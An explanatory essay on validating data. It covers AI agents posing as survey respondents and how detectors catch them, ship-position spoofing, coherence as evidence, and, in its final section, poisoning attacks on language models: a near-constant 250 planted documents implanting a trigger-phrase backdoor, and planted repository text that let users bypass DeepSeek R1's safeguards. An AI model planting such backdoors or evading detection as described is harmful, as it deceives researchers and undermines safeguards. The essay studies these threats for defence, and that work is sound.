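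In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood argued in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that these methods no longer work. He built an artificial respondent from OpenAI's model o4-mini. For each survey, the program assigns the model an age, education, income, party and state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers. It pauses for as long as a person would need to read each question, moves the mouse, and types one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

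Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the respondent failed 10 of the 6,000, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also did well on "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but that most people can't do, such as reciting the US Constitution, declining 97.7% of them.

Its answers were also coherent. Respondents with a higher assigned income reported higher rent. An 88-year-old "grandmother" had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because hers were grown up. When Westwood asked for state capitals, respondents with postgraduate degrees got 95.5% right and those who hadn't finished high school got 30.0%. He concluded that researchers could no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

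That conclusion is sound, however many such respondents exist. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise concludes that careful, coherent answers no longer reliably indicate good data. Westwood's experiment could not measure how often anyone does this, but he calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, 10 to 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, each false response would cost about five cents, while a person typically earns $1.50.

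### The dispute over how common they are

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, has a detector that ignores what respondents write. It looks for signs that an automated program is operating the browser. In Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, the company's researcher Andrew Gordon describes a test with people who had Prolific's highest approval ratings and five AI agents, programs that can complete a survey on their own. Each agent took the survey 25 times. The same survey contained six other checks:

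| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's detector | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% |

The bottom three rows support Westwood. The checks that depend on sensible answers missed most of the agents, even in a test by one of his critics.

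In April 2026, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues used the detector on 5,200 respondents in 13 samples (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% of the 400 responses in the remaining sample, which came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

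The flagged responses were mostly inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Gordon's group then gave the survey to real AI agents, which did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The group concluded that the detector had mostly flagged older, scripted bots, and that careless or dishonest people were a bigger problem than AI.

The detector's test was too small to support the claim of perfect accuracy. It made no errors on 124 human surveys and 125 machine surveys, so by the rule of three each error rate could still be about 2.4%. The share of responses that a detector flags is

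flag rate = bd + (1 − b)f

where b is the share of false responses, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. If f is 1%, the detector will flag 1% of responses even when every respondent is a person.

The detector's miss rate is harder to bound. A detection rate of 97.6% instead of 100% would barely change the estimate, but the 125 machine surveys came from only five agents, which is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a sixth. If another agent evaded it nine times out of ten, a flag rate of 1% could mean that 10% of the responses were false. A flag rate below 1% therefore can't establish the true rate by itself. The MTurk result is more secure, because a false alarm rate of 2.4% would explain only about 10 of the roughly 64 flagged responses.

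Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also make an argument that doesn't depend on the detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, they distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates in a survey panel without human involvement. They say Westwood demonstrated only an agent completing a survey, while his warnings concern agents in panels. Companies such as Prolific keep a lasting identity for each panel member, check devices and compare behaviour across many surveys. An agent in such a panel would have to build a credible history without resembling the other agents.

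This is a good reason to expect fewer false respondents on such panels, especially from anyone trying to run thousands of accounts. Westwood accepts that an attacker would need to create accounts and then be selected for the survey. A lasting identity gives less protection against a real person who passes the identity check and then lets an agent answer. We also can't use this argument to estimate how many false respondents there are.

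Rothschild and colleagues also object, fairly, that Westwood has withheld his code, so nobody else can test the artificial respondent. Westwood, also fairly, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the study's results because Prolific hasn't made the detector available to them.

Prolific has money at stake. It funded the study, Gordon and another author work there, and a third author used to advise it. In the open letter *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive (Bradley, 2026) promises to pay customers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. The study also found that panels like Prolific's give better value than marketplaces, and Bradley uses this finding to promote such panels. The academic authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them.

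Gordon and David Rothschild, the former adviser, also helped write the reply to Westwood, which disclosed both connections. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. Westwood turned down an invitation to join Gordon's study, citing Prolific's financial stake. His own stake is mainly his reputation, since his warning won a PNAS prize, as Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports. These interests make an independent test more valuable, though they don't show that anyone's figures are wrong.

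Outsiders can test a detector even if it is kept private. *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026) outlines a contest planned by CloudResearch, a competitor of Prolific. Researchers at MIT would mix 500 surveys completed by people with 500 from each competing agent, hide which is which, and publish how often people are flagged and how often agents are missed. If a detector flagged none of the 500 people, its false alarm rate would probably be below 0.6%.

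### A test with open data

The best measurement so far is from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026). They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They also gave it to several AI agents and to people on seven online platforms, and published the data.

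Only five tests were useful: typing rhythm, reCAPTCHA, one kind of reverse shibboleth, and two hidden instructions in transparent text, which a program can read but a person can't see. Some of the other tests caught hardly any agents, and more than 16% of the people failed the rest. Without the people tested in person, a researcher could have mistaken wrong answers to a difficult question for evidence of many bots.

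Zhang and colleagues counted a respondent as suspicious after failing any of the five. This flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person and every commercial agent with simple instructions. On the online platforms it flagged between 6.0% of respondents (Prolific) and 41.0% (MTurk). Rearranging the formula for the flag rate, with r as the flag rate, gives an estimate of the true share:

b = (r − f) / (d − f)

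With f at 2.4% and d at 100%, the estimate is 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for MTurk. The flag rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person, so the true share there could be close to zero.

These estimates are higher than Gordon's partly because the tests differ. People at home may paste in text or look up answers, and some of Zhang's tests flag this, whereas Prolific's detector flags only automation. Both studies found MTurk much worse than the others and Prolific among the cleanest.

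The tests also caught all six agents that outside experts had designed without knowing what the tests were. A seventh designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Nobody would use it to earn money from surveys, but the cost wouldn't deter someone who wanted to change a poll's results.

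Attempts to detect bots from the pattern of answers alone have been less successful. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might already be in one of their Prolific data sets, because of its response times and the similarity between consecutive responses. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept another researcher's demonstration that these signs were not enough to establish this. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed fewer than 3% of its questionnaire responses to people and the rest to bots. Later papers attributed most such responses to people answering badly.

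### People who use a chatbot for some answers

Many records are only partly written by people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. This could mean they were using an LLM, but people also copy text for innocent reasons, such as translating a question.

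In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers by time with 712,930 survey submissions, instead of inferring AI use from the answers. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had used it for 1.0% of the submissions. About 68% of the workers had done so at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

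The estimate depends on a language model's judgement of whether each conversation was relevant to the survey, though its judgements agreed fairly well with people's on 100 submissions. Three quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have, which would make the estimate too low. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users could make it too high.

The researchers who had commissioned the surveys approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment, almost exactly the same share as for the rest. They approved all 60 submissions where the workers' conversations showed that the instructions had forbidden AI. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A ticked box contains no wording to analyse, and Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open questions.

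Because so few workers were responsible, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many surveys. Twenty suspicious answers from the same account are stronger evidence than one. Combining evidence in this way requires the lasting identities that Rothschild and colleagues describe, so even judgements based on content work better with some record of origin.

Removing suspicious respondents after a poll is a weaker remedy than controlling who is recruited. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removal generally improves the data but that no single method works reliably. Westwood recommends recruiting in a more controlled way, for example from lists of postal addresses. Pollsters who choose respondents themselves have much less need to infer respondents' identities from their answers.

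### Inferring which source the data came from

A whole collection can carry clues to its origin that are too faint to see in one record. If a supplier copies a clinic's patient conversations and has a language model rewrite them, the copy may not share a single sentence with the original, but it will probably still cover the same complaints and favour some of the same words. Huang, Wu and colleagues call this combination of meaning and word choice a distributional fingerprint in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026).

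One method is for a data owner who suspects that somebody has trained a language model on their data without permission. The owner has the model write its own prompts, so that the owner's wording doesn't influence the result, and then generate a large sample of text from them. The owner measures how similar the sample is to the original data in meaning and vocabulary, and uses a statistical test to decide whether an independent source could explain the similarity.

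In one example, Huang and colleagues listed the eight most distinctive words in conversations from an online clinic. They trained a model on a paraphrased copy of the conversations, and six of those words were also among the eight most distinctive in its output. Only two of the eight were among the most distinctive words in a set of similar conversations that ChatGPT had invented. An older method, which checks whether particular records are unusually predictable to a model, wrongly suggested that the model had been trained on the invented conversations, because they were simpler and therefore more predictable.

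The same comparison could help a validator who suspects that a data set is a disguised copy of another, if the validator has a sample of the suspected original and similar data from an independent source. The independent data is necessary because two sets of medical conversations will always have a lot in common. Some clues are also easy to remove. One of the clinic's distinctive words, "ChatDoctor", looks more like a leftover label than a way of talking about illness, and a careful copier could delete it with a single search.

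### Knowing the source is not enough

In an opinion survey, whether a record is usable depends largely on its source, because a chatbot's answer isn't anyone's opinion, however sensible it sounds. For other purposes, the source is a weaker guide. The clinic with the faulty scale sent genuine measurements that were five kilograms too high, while DCLM built a useful filter using machine-written answers as examples of good text.

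Armstrong tested whether knowing a text's likely source helps in choosing training data. Models tend to get worse when developers repeatedly train them on machine-made text, so a source detector seems a reasonable way to decide which texts to keep. In each of three rounds, a small language model generated 160 passages, and Armstrong retrained it on 80 of them. One rule for choosing the 80 kept the passages that the detector was least able to tie to a single known source. Another kept those most predictable to a separate language model, and a control chose at random.

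After each round, Armstrong measured the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on 200 human-written paragraphs. Perplexity rose by an average of 7.4 points per round with the source rule, 7.5 with the predictability rule and 7.4 with random choice. The two rules had fewer than half of their selected passages in common, so their similar results weren't simply due to selecting the same text.

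With five runs for each rule, the experiment had about an even chance of missing a true difference of 1 point per round between the two rules, so a modest benefit remains possible. All the passages came from the model being trained, so Armstrong didn't test the more obvious use of a detector, keeping human text and discarding machine text. But the source rule did no better than drawing passages at random, even though it used a detector from the same family as the one that correctly identified the author of an unaltered passage 98.7% of the time.

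## Checking whether the data agree with themselves and with outside facts

To judge whether data are accurate, a validator has to compare them with something. The easiest comparisons need only the record itself, and the hardest need facts that someone has to find outside the data set.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

Morente-Oria (2025), in *Validation levels*, sorts the checks used for European official statistics by how much information they need. These examples follow that order:

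| Comparison | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The file with its agreed format | The second column contains dates | A description of the format |
| A record with itself | Male and female inhabitants add up to the total | One record |
| Records with each other | No country appears twice | The whole data set |
| A new batch with earlier ones | A figure has changed by no more than 10% since the last period | Earlier data |
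| The data with another source | Country A's recorded exports to country B match B's recorded imports from A | Data that somebody else collected |

A program can run the first three checks in seconds. Running them first makes sense because a file with a missing column will also fail many of the later checks. The last comparison may take weeks if somebody has to telephone hospitals, as happened with Surgisphere.

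The checks that take the least work are also the easiest to pass. Anyone who invents population figures for a town can make the numbers of men and women add up to the total. Morente-Oria (2025), in *Definitions*, therefore describes validation as a test of plausibility, which data can pass without being correct.

Genuine data can also fail these checks. A town's population may grow by more than 10% in a year if a new estate opens. Recorded exports and imports often differ because importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of the goods, while exporting countries leave them out. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at a record, but it justifies automatic rejection only if no correct record could break the rule, as with "weight is above zero".

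Writing the rules by hand also takes a long time for a data set with hundreds of columns. *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote 25 checks. Nine added useful coverage, four duplicated existing checks, and 12 ran without adding anything. The share of useful checks could be lower on other data, because the researchers judged the checks on the same three faulty batches they had used to generate them. Useless checks do little harm if they never raise an alarm, so having a model draft the rules and a person remove the useless ones seems a reasonable way to save work.

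### Comparing each batch with earlier ones

Many data sets grow in batches, such as each day's transactions. A validator can summarise each batch in a few numbers and look for sudden changes. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) describes a simulation with 120 hourly batches of changes to customer records. In normal batches, an average of 0.7% of contact updates had a blank email address, and at most 7.7% did. In one batch, the researchers planted a fault that left every address blank. The system held that batch back and raised no false alarms on the other 119.

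This was an easy test, since any threshold between 8% and 99% would have given the same result. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. With hourly batches, that would mean a false alarm every day or two, which might be tolerable for one column.

Instagram's data sets have at least 20,000 columns. If a program tracks six numbers for each column, it must compare 120,000 numbers every day. About 0.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations from the average, so a rule that flags such values would raise over 300 false alarms a day even if nothing were wrong.

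*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system at Meta that alerted the on-call engineer whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some improved its precision by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

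Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, identify several reasons for the false alarms. People use the app differently at weekends. Some figures, such as a running total of views, rise every day. Many columns also measure nearly the same thing, such as whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so a single harmless change can set off hundreds of alarms. Their system, GATE, works in four steps:

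1. Summarise each column for the day with six numbers: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share taken by the most common value, and how far the whole distribution has moved since the day before.
2. Turn each number into a z-score: subtract its average over the previous seven days and divide by its standard deviation over those days.
3. Group the columns that usually move together, and average the sizes of their z-scores within each group.
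4. Compare the day's group averages with those of each earlier day that had no known fault. Raise an alarm if the day is far even from the ones it most resembles.

GATE compares each day with individual earlier days, so it can match a Saturday with other Saturdays instead of with an average week. Step 3 deals with the overlapping columns. Suppose a group has 30 columns whose z-scores have an average size of 0.8 on an ordinary day. If one column's score jumps to 6, the group's average rises only to about 0.97. If a bug raises all 30 scores to 6, the average rises to 6. Grouping therefore removes many false alarms, but it can almost hide a fault in one column of a large group.

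The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram data sets, each covering about a month. They counted a day as bad if the models that used the data then performed noticeably worse, because a fault that doesn't affect the models isn't worth alerting an engineer about. They set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the bad days, then compared precision. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first data set and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times.

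Part of the difference between the two results comes from the base rate. In the second data set, 44% to 59% of days were bad, depending on how serious a problem had to be to count, so a system that raised an alarm every day would have had a precision of at least 44%. In the first, 17% to 33% of days were bad. 17% of a month is about five days, and with so few bad days, one extra false alarm changes the precision considerably. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact multiple could easily be different in another month.

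GATE also helped engineers find out why a model's performance had dropped, after they had already spent several days looking. Most of the model's more than 10,000 columns had at least one abnormal number, so a list of abnormal columns was useless. Many columns in the most abnormal group concerned audio, which pointed to a bug affecting sound.

Comparing batches can reveal only changes, so it misses a fault that is present from the beginning, like the error in the clinic's scale, because the fault is part of the baseline. Comparison also requires earlier data, and Shankar and colleagues say GATE needed at least a week of it before its alarms were meaningful.

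### False ship tracks

Large ships and all passenger ships must carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver, and AIS does not verify it.

Analysts first noticed some of the false positions by looking at maps. Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that monitors fishing through these broadcasts, describes a Chinese vessel, the *Lu Yan Yuan Yu 10*, that appeared to have sailed across Antarctica. Two of its staff shifted the track 85.3925 degrees east and 41.6962 degrees north. The shifted track ran along the coast of Argentina, through the Strait of Magellan and into the Peruvian port of Callao. A track that follows a winding strait and ends in a harbour almost certainly belongs there, whereas a short track might fit some coastline by luck. Staff have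 since seen a related pattern of shifts in 30 vessels.

Bjorn Bergman, of Global Fishing Watch and the environmental group SkyTruth, reports another pattern in *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*. Ships suddenly appeared to circle near San Francisco. One was the *Princess Janice*, a boat that takes crews to oil platforms off Nigeria. For two weeks in June 2019, it appeared to circle over Point Reyes in California, and later over Salt Lake City in Utah.

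A boat's reported position must be false if it is in Utah, but could be true if it is off the coast of California. A speed check would show that the *Princess Janice* couldn't have travelled from Nigeria to California in the time between two messages. One of the two positions must therefore be false, but the check wouldn't show which.

Bergman's team settled this by working out which satellites had received the messages. A satellite can pick up AIS signals only from a circle about 5,000 kilometres across. The method was:

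1. Look up which satellite received each message. One supplier, Spire, records this.
2. Use the satellite's orbit to calculate where it was at that moment.
3. Draw the circle within which it could receive a signal. The ship must have been somewhere inside.
4. Repeat this for the other messages and keep only the area that all the circles share.

The shared area was a stretch of the Nigerian coast and the nearby Gulf of Guinea, more than 12,000 kilometres from Point Reyes. Bergman also searched worldwide tracking data for similar circles. The Maritime Executive's *Mystery 12 Ships AIS Positions Thousands of Miles Off and Circling* puts the number of ships at 12. Antennas on land allow the same kind of check, because they can't receive signals from a ship in mid-ocean.

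The strongest checks use a fact that the forger doesn't control. Someone on board can make a transmitter broadcast any position, with a matching speed and course, but can't choose which satellite is overhead. Similarly, Surgisphere could write any number of deaths in its own tables but couldn't change Australia's official count.

Even this check is imprecise. A circle 5,000 kilometres wide exposes a false position on another continent, but not one 300 kilometres further along the same coast. The check also can't show why a position is wrong. Bergman had earlier found ships apparently circling near Chinese oil terminals, and a public map of fitness trackers showed the same rings. The people wearing the trackers had nothing to do with the ships, so something must have been disrupting GPS signals in the area, and the crews weren't necessarily falsifying anything.

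A ship's reported positions can be false because of outside interference one day and deliberate falsification the next. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) identifies three episodes of false positions from one tanker. It attributes the first, which lasted about half an hour on 5 July 2025, to outside interference. It describes the second, from 5 to 9 July, as very likely deliberate and the third, from 27 October to 8 December, as likely deliberate.

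Outside interference usually affects many ships at once, so researchers can search for it automatically. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) did this in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, with positions from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program flagged a position if it was on land, was more than 5 kilometres from where the ship should have been given its earlier movement, or implied a speed above 60 knots. It recorded an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's positions over 30 minutes were flagged. It then looked for places where the episodes of different ships overlapped.

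The program found 17,936 episodes from 2,663 vessels, and 31 areas where episodes kept recurring. Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence of GPS interference strong in at least 22 of these areas. Outside reports had already documented interference in 13 of the 31. The ships in a typical area sailed under 30 different flags, which makes a conspiracy among their crews unlikely. The program found the same areas with any limit from 2 to 10 kilometres in place of the original 5.

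To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran the program on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported interference. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in the median port and no more than 1% in any port. They can't calculate a detection rate because nobody has a list of all the real cases. The program ignores shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and anything that affects only one ship, so it would miss most of the single-ship falsification that Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth look for.

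Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, describe a public tool that uses a different test for agreement. It raises an alarm only when at least two ships jump from the same area, about 10 kilometres in radius, to positions within about 10 metres of each other. Some false alarms remained. Around Amsterdam, the tool flagged a similar pattern almost every day, which they suspect comes from faults in the data.

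### When agreement is evidence of truth

Two large ships can't both be within 10 metres of the same point, so if their reported positions agree that closely after a sudden jump, the agreement is evidence that the reports are false. Both receivers probably picked up the same false signal.

People more often treat agreement as evidence of truth. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable. Olsson explains in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) that Lewis thought agreement could strengthen credibility the witnesses already had but couldn't create it. Laurence BonJour later tried to justify beliefs about the world by their coherence alone.

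Probability theory can show how much agreement adds. Let L be the number of times likelier a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds of the claim by L:

odds after n reports = odds before × Lⁿ

Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each report is nine times likelier if the claim is true:

| Reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
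|---|---|---|
| One | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Two, independent | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Three, independent | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| Three, two of them copied from the first | 9 to 99 | 8% |

If 200 websites repeat one press release, a validator has only one report. The copies add no evidence because they would exist whether or not the claim was true.

We often don't know whether the reports are copies, and even a small chance of copying matters. Suppose that each source would report the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, which again gives an L of 9. If there is a 10% chance that the second and third sources copied the first, the probability that the claim is true after three reports falls from 88% to 41%. If there is a 50% chance, it falls to 14%. The probability falls this far because three independent sources would rarely all make the same mistake, so if the claim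 is false, copying is the most likely reason they agree.

Checking whether the sources are independent therefore deserves more effort than finding another one. Copies tend to share accidental features that accurate, independent sources need not share, such as a misspelt name, an odd rounding or a missing paragraph.

L also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them named Smith. If a witness names the right person half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the chance of the witness naming Smith is 50% if Smith is guilty and about 5.6% if not, so L is 9. With only two suspects, L would be 1 and the same witness would be useless. For the same reason, two hospital files that agree on a patient's exact date of birth are much better evidence of a match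 than two that agree on the patient's sex.

If L is 1, a single report doesn't change the probability, and neither does any number of agreeing reports, because Lⁿ is also 1. This is a problem for BonJour. *Against Coherence*, a review of a later book by Olsson in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that the witnesses' agreement supports their story only if each report would make it somewhat more probable by itself.

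The formula assumes that the reports are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and dropping that assumption may offer a way out. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* returns to a simple model of this kind, which its author had earlier used against BonJour's view. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses in the Smith case are perfectly reliable, and that otherwise both are always wrong and choose their wrong answers separately. One witness naming Smith then doesn't change the probability of guilt, because the chance of a witness naming Smith is 10% whether or not Smith is guilty. But two liars would rarely pick the same innocent person, so if both witnesses name Smith, the probability of guilt rises from 10% to 50%. The example works only if the liars don't coordinate, and anyone who deliberately fills a data set with false reports can make those reports agree.

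It is tempting to go further and give each data set a score for coherence, on the assumption that a higher score means the data are more likely to be true. Olsson discusses one such score for two statements, A and B:

coherence = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses both say "Steve did it". Each statement has a prior probability of 0.1, and so does their conjunction, so the coherence score is 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If both witnesses instead say "Steve, Martin or David did it", the score is 0.3/(0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3. The first pair of statements is more coherent, but it is also less likely to be true before we consider the witnesses' reliability.

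Olsson considers this comparison unfair, because the statements should be judged by how probable they are after somebody has reported them. But in 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that by this standard too, no measure of coherence can always rank the more probable story higher, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Olsson later proved a similar result for witnesses who might be either fully reliable or merely guessing. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses these "impossibility results".

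An invented example shows why. Two stories each consist of three statements, and a separate witness reports each statement. Before the reports, these are the probabilities that different numbers of statements are false:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Story B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |

Each false statement makes the set of reports L times less likely. If a₀ is the first probability in a row, a₁ the second and so on, the probability that the whole story is true after all three reports is

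a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

With weak witnesses (L = 2), this gives 31% for story A and 29% for story B. With better witnesses (L = 9), it gives 75% for A and 83% for B. A measure of coherence depends only on how the statements fit together, not on who reported them, so it ranks the two stories in the same order in both cases. Whichever story it ranks higher is therefore the less probable one in one of the cases.

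A coherence score can help people decide which records to read first, but it can't be converted into a probability that the data are true. Olsson points out that a good novel may be more coherent than reality, and Westwood's artificial survey respondents also gave very coherent answers. Agreement with a classifier has the same weakness if the classifier learned from the data under test, which is why confident learning missed most of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP.

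### True readings that looked wrong

Coherence checks can also reject data that are true but surprising. The usual example is the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply each spring. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978 but had published nothing about the decline. In the popular version of the story, NASA's software had discarded the low readings as errors, and nobody at NASA knew about them until the British paper appeared.

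The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who admits to having told that story many times, found it only partly true (*What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, 2017). The software did flag readings below 180 Dobson units, the usual measure of the amount of ozone overhead. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the satellite data, explain why in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The program calculated ozone from the light that reached the satellite, using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. Their totals ran from 200 to 650 units, which reflected what people had measured before, and the program couldn't produce reliable figures far outside that range.

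But the program flagged the readings without deleting them, and the team did notice. Processing was about nine months behind, so the readings from October 1983 weren't processed until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say staff spotted the problem within hours. The staff first suspected the instrument, which was well past its planned life of one year, but soon ruled that out.

The team then compared the readings with an independent source, the American station at the South Pole, which had a good record. The station had measured about 300 units in October 1983, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The station's figure was wrong because somebody had read the wrong channels on its instrument, but it made the satellite look wrong. The station's scientists withdrew the figures in 1986.

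Better evidence existed, but it didn't reach the team. Halley Bay didn't send its data to the world archive. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to another NASA centre in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but there is no record that anyone passed the question to the right group. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported low ozone over the Syowa station at a conference in 1984, with little effect. The NASA team had no confirmation until new readings from the South Pole arrived in October 1984. It submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper came out.

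Bhartia and McPeters have a reason to prefer this version, since the popular one makes their team look careless. Farman, however, said in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article that the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody had been looking. But the summary from December 1984 is good evidence that somebody had looked, and it predates January 1985, when Farman thought NASA had learned of the British results.

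Farman was right that someone should have reported how much data the software was flagging. A single low reading is probably an error, but thousands of low readings in one region and one season, with normal readings everywhere else, are much harder to explain as random errors. A validator should count flagged records by place, date and source, and investigate when they cluster. The cause may be a faulty instrument or a real change that the rules didn't allow for.

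The South Pole readings also show that relying on a single outside fact is risky, because it can be wrong even if the forger has no control over it. When the data and one trusted source disagree, a validator needs a third source, preferably one with different instruments and staff. NASA's team would have had one in 1984 if the archive had included Halley Bay's figures.

None of this is possible if somebody has already deleted the flagged records. Bhartia's team could reprocess its low readings because the program had kept them. Winkel and colleagues warn that some suppliers of ship-tracking data remove implausible positions before selling the data, which also removes the evidence of interference, and they chose a supplier that filtered as little as possible. Global Fishing Watch also filters its data, and its help page *Inconsistency in AIS filters leads to events without tracks* describes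 a side effect. A radar satellite detected the ship *Golden Grains*, and the system matched the detection with the ship's AIS signal, but the map shows no track for the ship at that time.

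## What injected false data does to the checks

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections describe accidental mistakes. RVL-CDIP's reviewers were looking for careless labels and Instagram's engineers for software bugs. Someone who plants false records can affect the assessment of a data set in four ways. The false records may pass as genuine, get into the reference set and change what a classifier treats as normal, or set off more flags than reviewers can handle. The possibility that they exist may also make people doubt genuine records.

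### How few planted documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models to find out how many planted documents it takes to change a model's behaviour. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data to teach it a harmless test behaviour, producing gibberish after a certain phrase.

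They measured success by how much the perplexity of the model's text rose after the phrase. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, yet they worked about equally well on both models. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

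The number of planted documents also mattered most in the group's other experiments. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German after a phrase. Varying the share of planted text from 0.1% to 5% made little difference when models had seen the same number of planted examples. In another, the researchers planted examples in the much smaller data sets that developers use to adjust a finished model, and increasing the genuine examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

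Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that so few planted documents become harder to find by sampling as collections grow. They also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The developers of the model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Planted text can therefore reach a widely used model, though we can't tell from this case how many documents that usually takes.

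Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour survives later training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. The behaviours they tested were simple, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model, so applying the result to the largest commercial models means extrapolating.

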